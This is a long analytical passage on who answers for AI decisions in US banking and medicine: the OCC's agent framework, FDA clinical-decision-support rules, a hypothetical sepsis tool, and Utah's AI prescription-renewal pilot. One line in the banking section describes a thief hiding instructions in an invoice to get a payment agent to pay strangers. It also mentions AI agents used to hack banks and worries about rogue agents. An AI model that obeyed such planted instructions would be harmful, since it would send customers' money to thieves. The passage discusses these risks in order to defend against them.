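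Morrison Foerster lists factors a bank could weigh for each use before launch and again when something material changes. They include how far the bank can reverse a decision, its effect on customers and on the bank's finances, the software's autonomy and permissions, the sensitivity of the data, and whether anyone can explain the result. The agent that reads a business customer's invoices and moves money to keep the accounts above agreed minimums would rank high on most of these. It would rank especially high if it could pay outsiders, because the bank may never recover money sent to the wrong person. The rule that blocks online transfers above $10,000 would usually rank lower, because staff can release a blocked payment.

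Human oversight helps determine an agent's ranking, but the OCC also suggests more direct oversight for uses with higher consequences, which makes the process circular. A bank could move an agent into a lower class by assigning someone to approve its transfers, even if that person clicks through hundreds an hour. It would be safer to classify the agent as if it had no human oversight and then decide how much it needs.

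The framework also defines risk tiers and gives a method for sorting systems into them. The OCC labels both the definitions and the method "illustrative". A bank can define its own tiers, and placing an agent in a high tier does not create a legal duty for anyone to approve it.

### Permissions and human control

Agents take actions instead of producing estimates, so validators need a test other than accuracy. Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands*, a blog post on the April guidance, proposes asking whether an action is "authorized, reversible and bounded". The OCC's framework is close to that test because it treats reversibility as a factor in risk and devotes one component to what an agent may do.

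Under the permitted-use component, as Morrison Foerster summarises it, a bank may document what an agent is and is not for, who or what may start it, which data and systems it may reach, what actions it could take, and when a person should review or suspend it. For the agent that manages a customer's cash, the document might allow transfers of up to $100,000 between the customer's own accounts, forbid payments to anyone else, and require a review whenever an invoice shows new bank details. The framework also suggests treating an agent's permissions and tools as part of the bank's attack surface, the points where an intruder could get in. Narrow permissions improve security because a thief who hides instructions in an invoice gains little if the agent cannot pay strangers.

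The framework uses both human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop control. It describes a human on the loop as having the "authority and practical ability to intervene". If an agent's transfers settle within seconds and the bank cannot recall them, the person watching the screen may have the authority to intervene but no practical ability to do so.

How closely people should be involved may depend on the consequences, the agent's autonomy, whether the bank can undo the action, and the volume of work. Higher volume makes individual approval more time-consuming, but it also multiplies any error. If a bank's agent makes 6,000 transfers a day, approving every one at 30 seconds each would take 50 hours a day, the full-time work of more than six people. Holding only the largest 1% for approval would take half an hour, but the other 5,940 would then depend on limits and monitoring. The framework suggests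 that monitoring may look at rare, harmful events as well as average performance. This is sensible, since an agent that handles 99.99% of a million transfers correctly still gets 100 wrong.

The framework also addresses what happens when a supplier replaces an agent's language model, a change for which the April guidance calls for no new approval. A bank may update the permitted-use document and reassess the risk after any material change. The framework lists a change of model or provider as a reason to review privacy again. It also says banks may need to adapt the scope, frequency and independence of checks for models that vendors update continuously and that may give different outputs for the same input. The bank still has to decide whether an update is material, which it can do only if it learns about the update.

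The framework suggests that a bank's planning for failures may cover outside agents that come in through its channels, such as a customer's personal AI assistant that logs in and pays a bill. The bank did not deploy that agent and may have no owner to name for it, and the customer may not have chosen the particular payment.

### Whether anyone has to sign for an agent

A bank could use the framework's suggestions to build a proper sign-off for agents. According to Morrison Foerster, the board and senior management "may" identify accountable executives and an owner for each use, and assign their responsibilities. The bank may also keep a complete inventory that links each agent's limits to its owner, and give someone authority to approve the agent at "meaningful lifecycle gates", which presumably include launch and major changes. If the bank did all this, a named person would have accepted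 responsibility for a particular agent within written limits.

The agencies dropped several of these arrangements, including the named owner, from the model guidance in April, so an OCC examiner now has more written material on who might answer for an agent than on who should answer for a credit model. But the material on agents is permissive, and the document containing it sets no expectations for banks.

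The framework therefore doesn't require anyone to sign for an AI agent's decisions. It gives examiners a good reason to ask American Banker's question, whether a bank can name the person responsible for each agent, but a bank that can't answer hasn't breached any standard in the framework. To fault the bank, an examiner would have to argue that running the agent without an owner was unsafe or unsound, which is much easier after a loss.

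The OCC was stricter with its own framework, which it prepared with the help of AI. A footnote states that a human "reviewed, edited, and approved" the content, and Newsroom America reports that James M. Gallagher, the chief national bank examiner, signed the document.

Even if a bank follows every suggestion, the signature may cover only the agent's use within its limits. If the agent moves money that a customer needed for wages while staying within those limits, the owner would have to explain why they allowed it. No one would have approved that specific transfer unless the bank had required human approval for it.

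### State examiners and the questions banks already face

The OCC's framework is for examiners of national banks, which include some of the largest US banks, such as JPMorgan Chase. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks by number, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). On 16 September 2026, seven weeks before the OCC acted, the state agencies' umbrella group, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), released its own AI guide, with questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use.

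According to the CSBS press release carried by Targeted News Service, the guide covers state-chartered banks and state-licensed nonbank financial firms. The federal bank guidance does not address the nonbank firms. The guide also covers generative AI, which the federal guidance excludes, as PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026) points out. By mid-November state regulators were making AI part of routine supervision, and PYMNTS's *State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process* (2026) describes them as giving firms "more concrete expectations" for documenting how they use AI, manage its risks and protect consumers. The OCC, by contrast, says its framework sets no expectations for banks. CSBS is an association and cannot make rules for banks, so a binding duty to name an agent's owner would have to come from a state's law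 or regulator.

Federal regulators were asking about agents before the OCC published its framework. Reuters reported on 13 October that three top US regulators, including the Federal Reserve, were questioning banks about advanced AI (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*). Unnamed sources said the questions included whether banks deploy Chinese-developed technology, use agents in cyber defence, and can control increasingly autonomous systems. Some sources feared that cyberattacks or rogue agents could undermine global financial stability. Earlier that month, the security company CrowdStrike had said that a person in China probably used a Chinese-developed agent and Anthropic's Claude Code to hack South Korean banks.

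Given these worries, it makes sense for regulators to ask about control first. But none of the questions that Anand and colleagues list is about who approved an agent. A bank could have a well-tested way to shut down its agents even if nobody had accepted responsibility for using them.

In July Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, favoured lighter regulation of low-risk AI, according to Campbell (2026), in *Bowman*. The OCC's ranking by consequences is compatible with that, because it would let a bank spend little effort on a drafting tool. The ranking does not specify what a bank must do for uses with serious consequences.

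In April the three federal agencies promised a formal request for information "in the near future" about how banks use AI, with generative systems and agents among the topics. The request will invite evidence and comments but won't require anyone to sign for anything. Roval AI expects a comment period, a proposal and final guidance to follow, and estimates that binding guidance specific to agents is twelve to thirty-six months away, or between 2027 and 2029 counting from the spring of 2026. This estimate is a guess based on how slowly such processes usually move, and it may be optimistic to expect binding guidance, since the agencies made their April guidance on ordinary models expressly unenforceable.

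## Medical software: when the maker answers for a decision and when the clinician does

American medicine divides responsibility for a device between its maker and the clinician who uses it, whereas a bank that runs a model usually answers for it alone. The maker answers to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for whether the device is safe and effective for its intended use, meaning the purpose the maker declares for it. The clinician answers to a state licensing board and to the courts for the patient's care. If an infusion pump delivers twice the dose a nurse entered, the FDA will want an explanation from the maker, but if the pump works and the doctor ordered twice the right dose, the doctor has to explain.

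Federal law also bars the FDA from interfering with a practitioner's authority to prescribe a legally marketed device to a patient for any condition, including one the maker never declared.

For software that advises doctors, this division depends on whether the law counts the software as a device. If it does, the maker and the clinician each answer for their part. If it doesn't, the maker has no obligations to the FDA for the software, and only the clinician answers to a regulator for a decision based on its advice. A patient could still try to sue the maker.

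### The four criteria

Congress drew the line in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, which added section 520(o)(1)(E) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Software that supports clinical decisions is not a device if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test instrument, or a pattern or signal from a system that takes measurements from the body.
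2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as test results, discharge summaries or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that the maker does not intend the professional to rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

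The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency currently interprets these criteria. Unlike the statute, the guidance does not bind the FDA or anyone else.

The first two criteria concern what goes into the software. A single blood glucose result from a laboratory is medical information, which software may analyse without counting as a device. Repeated readings from a glucose monitor worn on the body form a pattern, and software that analyses them is a device. The FDA acknowledges a continuum between the two and gives examples instead of a numerical cutoff. It counts five consecutive intervals between heartbeats as a pattern, along with hourly readings of heart rate and blood oxygen.

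The third criterion depends on who receives the advice and how much it leaves them to decide. Health care professionals include nurses, pharmacists and technologists as well as doctors, but not patients or the relatives who look after them. Software that gives patients this kind of advice is therefore a device, though the FDA chooses not to enforce its rules for some low-risk kinds. Software also fails the criterion if its maker intends it to replace or direct the professional's judgment. Software that ranks treatments for an irregular heartbeat meets the criterion because the doctor still has to choose among them.

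The fourth criterion matters most in deciding who answers for a decision. In effect, Congress released makers from device regulation on condition that a professional could check the software's reasoning, a step known as independent review. To support this review, the FDA recommends that the maker state the software's purpose and intended users, identify the data it needs, and describe in plain language how the algorithm was developed and tested, on which patients and with what results. The output should also flag missing or unexpected data in the patient's record. A maker can't use the algorithm's complexity or trade secrecy as a reason to leave this information out.

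Two of the FDA's examples show that disclosure can determine whether software is a medical device. Both programs analyse a database of clinical studies and rank approved treatments for a patient, one for cancer and the other for depression. The cancer program is not a device, because the doctor can see the full study reports, the strength of each study and which ones best match the patient. The depression program is a device, because it withholds the full reports and doesn't identify the best matches. The classification depends on whether the doctor could find a mistake. The danger of a mistake doesn't explain it, since bad advice on chemotherapy is probably at least as dangerous as bad advice on antidepressants.

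The fourth criterion concerns what the maker intends and enables, so software can stay outside device regulation even if a doctor accepts every suggestion without reviewing the basis for it. The FDA does account for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong, by considering how automated the software is and how urgent the decision is. It considers software intended for critical, time-sensitive decisions unable to meet the criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice.

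Language models make independent review even harder because they can write a fluent explanation that has little to do with how they reached the recommendation. A doctor can check the explanation against the guideline it cites, and that may satisfy the statute. But the FDA also wants professionals to be able to understand how the software applied its logic to the patient.

### What the FDA changed in January 2026

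The FDA revised its guidance on 6 January 2026 without first asking for public comment. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls this unusual for changes of this size. Marty Makary, the FDA commissioner at the time, presented the revision as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation".

The most substantive change affects software that gives a single recommendation. The 2022 guidance classed software as a device if it offered one specific answer instead of a list of options. Gonzalez and Newberger point out that the FDA removed that sentence but kept the principle behind it, that software fails the third criterion if it provides a specific preventive, diagnostic or treatment output or directive. The FDA also added an exception for cases where only one option is clinically appropriate. If the software otherwise meets all the criteria, the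 FDA will exercise enforcement discretion, meaning it does not intend to enforce the device rules. Gonzalez and Newberger find the result a bit confusing. On the most natural reading, such software is still legally a device, and the FDA could resume enforcing the rules without asking Congress.

The FDA's examples keep the exception fairly narrow. A program may estimate a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. It comes under full oversight if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours or also uses genetic data with no established relevance to the diagnosis.

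On 29 January the FDA replaced the 6 January text with the version current as of December 2026. The FDA describes the change as a minor correction that deleted references to time-critical decision-making from two pages to match the earlier update. Urgency still counts under the fourth criterion and still appears in many of the FDA's examples of software that is a device.

Law firms considered the January revision modest. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) describes helpful clarifications but no fundamental deregulatory shift, and Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the updates incremental. The exception still matters for sign-off because it allows software to narrow a doctor's options from five antibiotics to one without requiring a regulator to review it, so the doctor only has to agree rather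 than choose.

### One sepsis tool in several versions

A company might sell hospitals a tool that reads patients' records and helps choose antibiotics for sepsis, an uncontrolled reaction to infection that can kill within hours. Whether the tool is a medical device depends on when staff use it and what it does with its conclusion.

The mildest version of the tool is used on the third day of treatment, when the patient is stable and the laboratory has identified the bacterium. It lists four antibiotics that could replace the drug given in the emergency room. It also shows the guideline it used, the test results behind each suggestion and any gaps in the record. The doctor has the afternoon to decide. If the tool uses laboratory reports and notes rather than raw signals, it can meet all four criteria for exemption from device regulation.

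The company then changes the tool to name one antibiotic. If allergies and resistance have ruled out the others, the exception for single recommendations should apply. One of the FDA's examples is software that recommends a specific approved antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. But if three drugs would do and the tool presents only one, it gives a specific treatment output and fails the third criterion. The same program could therefore qualify for the exception for one patient but not for another. A careful maker would have the program show a list whenever more than one drug is reasonable. The FDA accepts a similar design for a program that offers several diagnoses, or just one when the alternatives are highly improbable.

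In the most automated version, the tool sends the order to the pharmacy and a nurse gives the drug. No professional receives a recommendation to consider, so the tool fails the third and fourth criteria and is a device, even if it adds a clear explanation to the record afterwards. None of the guidance's examples describes a tool that places an order by itself, but this result follows from the criteria.

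Software sold to support urgent clinical decisions is a medical device. For example, the FDA regulates a tool sold to watch for early signs of sepsis and alert a nurse, because its alarm gives a specific diagnostic output and supports a time-critical decision. This applies even if the nurse examines the patient and a doctor signs every order.

| What the tool does | Status under the January 2026 guidance | Who chooses the drug for this patient |
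|---|---|---|
| Lists several antibiotics on day three, with reasons | Not a device if it meets all four criteria | Doctor |
| Names the only appropriate antibiotic | FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules | Doctor |
| Names one of several appropriate antibiotics | Device | Doctor |
| Alerts staff to possible sepsis | Device | Doctor |
| Orders the antibiotic itself | Device | Software |

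Only the last version initiates a treatment decision itself. Device law makes the company responsible for the tool but does not require a clinician to sign for the order.

### What the maker signs for

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Makers can sell most Class I devices, which carry low risk, without prior review. Most Class II devices need clearance, which the maker gets by showing that the device is substantially equivalent to one already lawfully on the market. Class III devices generally need approval, which requires the maker to demonstrate safety and effectiveness directly. New kinds of device with low or moderate risk can take a separate route called De Novo.

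Someone at the company signs a statement in the clearance application that, to the best of their knowledge, the information is truthful and accurate and leaves out no material fact. Nobody at the company or the FDA signs for what the device later recommends for a particular patient. If the device proves unsafe, the maker may have to recall it and defend lawsuits, and the FDA can ask a court to stop its sale.

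The FDA clears software for a particular intended use. If it clears the sepsis alert for adults in intensive care, the company may not promote the alert for children in the emergency room. A doctor may still use it for those children, but then has to answer for that choice.

Makers of medical software keep changing it, and they ordinarily need a new clearance for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A maker can include a predetermined change control plan in its first application. The plan describes the changes the maker expects, sets out how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can introduce those changes without applying again. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the first plans emerged as early as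 2020, several years before Congress authorised them.

A plan for the sepsis alert might allow the company to retrain it every six months, provided that each new version catches at least 85% of the cases in a fixed test set and raises no more false alarms than the last. The plan would not cover a version for children. The FDA would accept a range of future versions with one authorisation, but it would see the limits and the tests beforehand. This is much stricter than the April 2026 guidance for banks that change a model.

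### The European Union

European law also starts from intended use. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, software is generally a device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing or treating individual patients, and it does more with the data than store, transmit or search it. The regulation has no counterpart to the fourth American criterion, so a doctor's ability to check the software's reasoning does not exempt it.

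Classification depends on how much harm a wrong decision could do. The regulation's Rule 11 places software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment in Class IIa or higher. The software goes into Class IIb if such a decision could lead to a serious deterioration in health or to surgery, and into Class III if it could lead to death or irreversible harm. In each of these classes, an independent assessor called a notified body must examine the maker's work before the product goes on sale. The sepsis tool's day-three list would therefore be a device in Europe, and it might belong in Class III because the wrong antibiotic can kill a patient with sepsis. In the United States, the same list can fall outside device regulation.

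In the EU, Article 15 also requires each manufacturer to have at least one "person responsible for regulatory compliance", with either a relevant degree and a year's experience or four years' experience in the field. Small companies may use an outsider who is permanently available to them. The responsible person must ensure that the company checks devices before release, keeps the technical documents up to date, monitors products after sale and reports serious incidents. The company may not penalise them for doing the job properly.

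The article gives the named person less responsibility than its title implies. That person is responsible for making sure the checks and reports are done, while the manufacturer remains responsible for the device. The manufacturer accepts that responsibility in a declaration of conformity, which another employee may sign. Still, a regulator can ask a specific person why an incident report never arrived, as with senior managers at British banks.

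These are the rules as of December 2025, when the European Commission proposed simplifying the regulation, including how it classifies software.

### The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI

Few generative AI products have gone through the American regulatory system. Innolitics, a consultancy for device makers, cites one called UpDoc in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). The FDA cleared UpDoc in December 2025 for a narrow function under a clinician's supervision. It uses a language model to hold a conversation but follows a fixed protocol. MedTech Dive, however, reports that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. The two sources may differ on what counts as regulated use, since the protocol constrains UpDoc's medical decisions.

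In a discussion paper of 18 August 2026, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (docket FDA-2026-N-7874), the FDA asked for views on how to regulate such products. The paper is not even draft guidance, and the agency states that it proposes no change in policy. The FDA usually tests software on a representative sample of inputs and outputs. According to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, the agency fears that generative AI may have too large a range of inputs and outputs for this to be practical.

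*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) sets out two axes for judging risk. The first is how independently a function acts, which has four levels: giving information without directing anyone, directing someone to act, acting under a professional's supervision, and acting fully autonomously. The second is how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on an incorrect output.

A function can rank high on one axis and low on the other. Innolitics reports that the FDA places advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy low on the chart and advice on whether chest pain warrants an emergency room visit high, though both only provide information. Software that automatically prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection ranks below software that automatically starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. The sepsis tool that places its own orders would rank near the top of both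 axes. A maker cannot lower a ranking by adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction. A function may rank higher if patients use it, because they cannot easily check the answer. The law firm WSGR adds that the same output may carry a different risk for a generalist than for a specialist.

The axes, like the OCC's ranking of bank software, describe risk but do not determine what follows from it. Covington notes that the FDA does not use them to decide whether a function is a device, which of the three classes it belongs to, or how much evidence each part of the chart would require.

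### Testing software as if it were a trainee

The FDA is considering whether to assess generative AI devices in somewhat the same way as medical trainees. Examiners test only a sample of what a medical student knows, and senior doctors then watch the student at work. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) quotes a description of the FDA's approach as "inspired, at a high level, by how human clinicians are evaluated and credentialed".

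The maker would begin with benchmarking, which means running the finished product through many standard tests without patients. According to Innolitics, the FDA suggests ten elements to choose from, including whether the device recognises an emergency, indicates when it is uncertain, adjusts a dose for weight or kidney function, and works with different accents. The maker would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions. It could run the device on old cases, run it on live cases with the output hidden from staff, or have it talk to actors playing patients. Some devices would need a prospective study, occasionally a randomised trial.

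Doctors and medical devices both have to pass tests, but accountability for their decisions differs. A doctor who passes the examinations receives a licence, and a board can later summon that doctor to explain a particular decision. When a device passes, its maker may sell it. The maker can explain how it tested the device, but may be unable to explain why the device gave a particular patient certain advice.

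The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Makers could repeat the benchmarks, have independent clinicians review samples of real outputs, and watch for declining performance. Innolitics, which sells related services and whose author has argued for this trade since 2024, reasons that a study before launch measures one version at one moment, while monitoring catches failures nobody could have predicted. That is a fair point, but monitoring catches those failures only after they have reached patients. Lenz notes that the FDA has offered a similar trade in earlier guidance but has been reluctant to make it in practice.

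### Agents and borrowed models

The FDA notes that some AI agents may be medical devices and others may not, depending on what they do. An agent that books a follow-up appointment probably isn't a device, but one that reads a kidney test and changes a drug dose probably is. Covington reports that the FDA proposes no separate framework for agents but asks whether they need additional evaluation and oversight.

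One of the ten benchmarking elements applies only to agents. It would test whether an agent plans within safe limits, recognises when a tool has failed, and stops for a person's approval before an irreversible action. Requiring that approval would restore a human decision at some of the points where it matters most, but much would depend on how "irreversible" is defined. For example, a hospital can cancel an antibiotic order until a nurse gives the first dose, so a maker could argue that the order itself needs no approval.

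Many makers will build their devices on a language model from another company, which may update it at any time. A change control plan is of limited use if the maker does not know what the next update will alter. The FDA asks which contracts and technical controls would let makers detect such updates and respond. It also suggests a voluntary "master file", through which a model's developer could give the FDA confidential information for device makers to cite. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) points out that the file would not authorise the model for any use in a device, and that device makers would still have to demonstrate safety and effectiveness. The maker would therefore answer for the model's part in the device, even though it may not be able to inspect the model.

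### Who should answer, according to the comments

The FDA accepted comments until 19 October and received more than 500, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Groups representing hospitals and doctors raised the clearest dispute over responsibility. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that they want technology companies to be responsible for the devices' safety and performance, because the makers are best equipped to evaluate them.

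The argument is strong for software that acts alone, because a doctor who never saw an order had no chance to stop it, and a hospital can't test a language model as thoroughly as its developer can. It is weaker for software that advises. The doctor may know that the patient stopped taking a medicine last week, which the maker can't know. A doctor who no longer answers for accepting bad advice also has less reason to check it. Providers have an interest in the outcome too, because they face the malpractice suits. Their position is not new. Healthcare Dive reported that when the FDA asked earlier about monitoring AI devices in use, medical groups wanted manufacturers to do the reporting, while device companies opposed new requirements.

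The U.S. Chamber of Commerce is the largest US business federation, and its members include device makers, AI developers and health systems. Its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) concentrates on the chart's axes, independence and consequences. The Chamber supports considering both but wants the FDA to decide first whether a function is a device. It objects to turning the chart into a new classification system and warns that sharp boundaries would encourage makers to design products around those boundaries instead of the actual risk. It also asks for worked examples, because two makers could otherwise describe similar products differently.

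The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also dislikes the word "competency". It wants the FDA to test whether a device can do specified tasks, such as recognising when a patient needs urgent care, without implying that the software has general competence like a person's. This would suit a system built on intended use, because a maker can show evidence that its device does the tasks it declares but can't show that the device is competent at medicine in general.

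The American Medical Association called for risk-based oversight that protects patients and supports responsible innovation. The FDA has said the responses will inform future guidance. Covington thinks formal policy could take months or years, since the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and the key guidance years later.

### Can the FDA regulate a software doctor?

Some legal experts question the FDA's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties and worry about confusion among regulators, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. The FDA leaves open whether its ideas fall within its existing powers or would need new ones.

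The FDA's power over the product looks fairly secure. Federal law defines a device partly by whether its maker intends it for diagnosis or treatment, and a program remains a device even if it becomes good enough to work without a doctor. The FDA's authority is less certain if it judges software by the standards of a profession, because states license doctors and Congress has told the agency not to interfere with how they practise. A federal examination modelled on medical training could look like a medical licence. Lenz nevertheless thinks that the proposals for testing before sale appear to fit within existing processes, and that the ideas for monitoring afterwards may require new authority.

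FDA clearance would also not settle whether the software may prescribe. Under federal law, a prescription drug needs a prescription from a licensed practitioner, and the states decide whom to license. The sepsis tool that orders antibiotics could therefore be a lawful device and still need a clinician to approve each order. A resolution that the AMA received in March 2026 asked the association to draft model legislation against using AI as a substitute for a physician in prescribing, and against independent licences for AI "providers". Utah, by contrast, lets AI systems issue some prescriptions under state-approved pilots.

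## AI prescribing in Utah: a decision claimed by two regimes and signed by no clinician

Utah was the first US state to let software decide whether to renew a patient's prescription. On 6 January 2026 it announced an agreement with Doctronic, a New York start-up that offers an AI health assistant and video visits with human doctors. The agreement covers about 190 common drugs for long-term conditions, including blood pressure pills, antidepressants and birth control. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) presented Doctronic as the first AI to "legally prescribe routine refills". The pilot had begun in December, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026).

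Doctors have had a larger part in the pilot than the announcement suggested. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that after seven months they were still approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. But the agreement allows for this advance approval to end.

### From the pill bottle to the pharmacy

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) is the contract that sets out what happens at each step. Although it is titled a draft, the parties signed it in October 2025.

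1. The patient opens a free account, proves their identity through an outside verification service, and photographs the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The software reads the drug and dose from the picture and matches the name to the patient. It then checks Surescripts, a national network that holds pharmacy records, for a more recent prescription.
3. A chatbot asks what the drug is for, whether it works, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests.
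4. The software compares the answers with clinical guidelines. It then either sends the pharmacy a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor.

A doctor takes over if Surescripts shows a different dose, the answers conflict, the case falls outside the guidelines, or the patient may be having complications from the drug. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor. The AI is not allowed to start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance, and after a limited number of renewals the patient must see a clinician. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a law firm's summary, gives the price as $4 per renewal.

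Under the contract, doctors would approve renewals in advance for the first 250 patients, review every renewal after the fact for the next 1,000, and then check 5–10% each month. (Fierce Healthcare instead describes the second phase as a 10% sample.) The state has since tightened the first step. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs now completes that step separately, after 250 prescriptions within the group and with the office's approval. This is an improvement because a good record with cholesterol pills proves little about blood thinners. If the groups follow the contract's drug classes, which number at least nine, doctors will approve at least 2,250 renewals before the AI can renew drugs in every group without advance approval.

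### The rules Utah agreed not to enforce

Utah authorised the software through a regulatory sandbox rather than a medical licence. In a sandbox, a state suspends some of its rules for one company for a limited time to test a product. The legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 to run the programme. The office cannot waive another agency's rules alone, so the Division of Professional Licensing, which disciplines doctors, also signed the contract. The first term ran for twelve months, to October 2026, and any extension requires a new decision by the office.

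The division promised not to treat the AI's renewals as unlicensed practice, and not to enforce certain telehealth rules if the software followed the agreed steps. It also promised not to discipline a doctor working for Doctronic whose only part in a renewal was "being the named prescriber" and who had no direct contact with the patient or another provider.

The third promise matters most for sign-off, because every one of these prescriptions goes out under a human doctor's name, licence and national identification number. The office describes that doctor as approving the prescription either directly or through a protocol that doctors set for the AI. In the first phase, the signature covers a single decision that the doctor has read. In later phases it covers the protocol, although it still appears on an order for one patient. A pharmacist may be unable to tell from the order which of the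 two the signature covers. The contract requires Doctronic to mark renewals as AI-generated in every phase, so that label does not distinguish them.

The office also says that licensing standards for the responsible doctors are "untouched". That may be literally true, since the division gave up enforcement but left the rules in place, but a doctor whom the division has promised not to discipline is much less accountable.

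### Device or practitioner

Utah could waive only its own rules. The contract leaves federal law in force and makes Doctronic responsible for any federal permission it needs, so it matters whether the software is also a medical device.

Utah and Doctronic hold that prescribing is part of the practice of medicine, which the states regulate. Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, replies that software used this way meets the definition of a device in FDA guidance. Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, doesn't think the device rules suit such software, because the FDA designed them for tools with narrow tasks. He would prefer national standards of competence and a form of licensing, and he objects to a state and a company deciding the matter between themselves.

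Bressman's reading of the device rules looks right for the later phases. Software that sends a renewal straight to the pharmacy gives no professional a recommendation to review, just like the sepsis tool that places its own orders. In the first phase, Doctronic could argue that it only advises the reviewing doctor, though the chatbot also deals directly with patients. UpDoc is a precedent. It adjusts insulin doses and orders laboratory tests under its FDA clearance, according to *AI and Healthcare Regulation in 2026* (Sherman, 2026). Adjusting insulin is riskier than continuing a blood pressure pill at the same dose, but that difference does not determine whether software is a device.

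Utah's argument also has a problem whether the prescriber is the software or a doctor. If it is the software, the state can fairly claim to be regulating medical practice, but federal law requires a licensed practitioner and the software has no licence. If it is the doctor named on the order, the prescription is easier to defend under federal law, but the software then looks like a product that the doctor uses, and the FDA regulates such products. The state described the software as the prescriber in its January announcement and the doctor as the prescriber in its later answers to the public.

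The FDA has not asserted authority over the pilot. Dinsmore reports that early in the year the agency declined to comment because it considered the pilot outside its purview. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* reports that a spokesperson said in July that the FDA had not authorised any AI chatbots and wanted to encourage innovation while keeping safety central. Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had asked for permission.

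State and federal rules could both apply to the same software, but Utah suspended its rules by contract, and the FDA has not publicly applied its own.

### The doctors object

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the pilot only after it had gone live and, in a letter of 20 April, recommended suspending it immediately. The eleven of its fourteen members who signed argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical decision about doses, side effects and interactions, and that patients who keep renewing without one may stay on outdated treatment for years. The board's chair, Alan Smith, gave The Philadelphia Inquirer the example of blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer.

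The next day, the state refused to stop the pilot. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials answered that a doctor was reviewing every renewal, that outside clinicians had vetted the plan, and that the board's role was advisory. The doctor's review was a good reason not to stop the pilot that week, but it did not answer the board's objection to the later phases, when a renewal could reach the patient before any doctor had read it.

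Two weeks later the state conceded part of the argument in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), which examined whether Doctronic should have to see a patient's full health record. The office pointed out that ordinary practice is often no better informed. Utah pharmacists may give a 30-day emergency refill without the prescriber's authorisation, and covering doctors often approve refill requests in batches with little individual review. But the office admitted that a pharmacist or emergency doctor usually has other information, such as an in-person conversation or a physical examination, and that a full record is most useful for long-term illness.

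The office recommended a compromise in which Doctronic would ask patients to share their records or take a free video appointment, and would record why any of them declined. The office argued that a strict requirement would add little because the drug list already excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the same memorandum proposed requiring current laboratory results for three drugs that prevent blood clots, and a blood test for patients on a common diuretic, so the board's worry about the list was well founded. The state has since removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and has set up a working group with the board.

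The American Medical Association warned that "prescription renewals aren't routine checkboxes" and wants AI to support doctors rather than replace them. In Drug Topics' *Utah Launches Pilot Program for AI Chatbot to Renew Prescriptions* (2026), the pharmacy professor David Nau points out that a pharmacist can measure a patient's blood pressure before renewing a blood pressure drug, but the AI can't. He adds that the patient's usual doctor would not learn of the renewal without looking for it.

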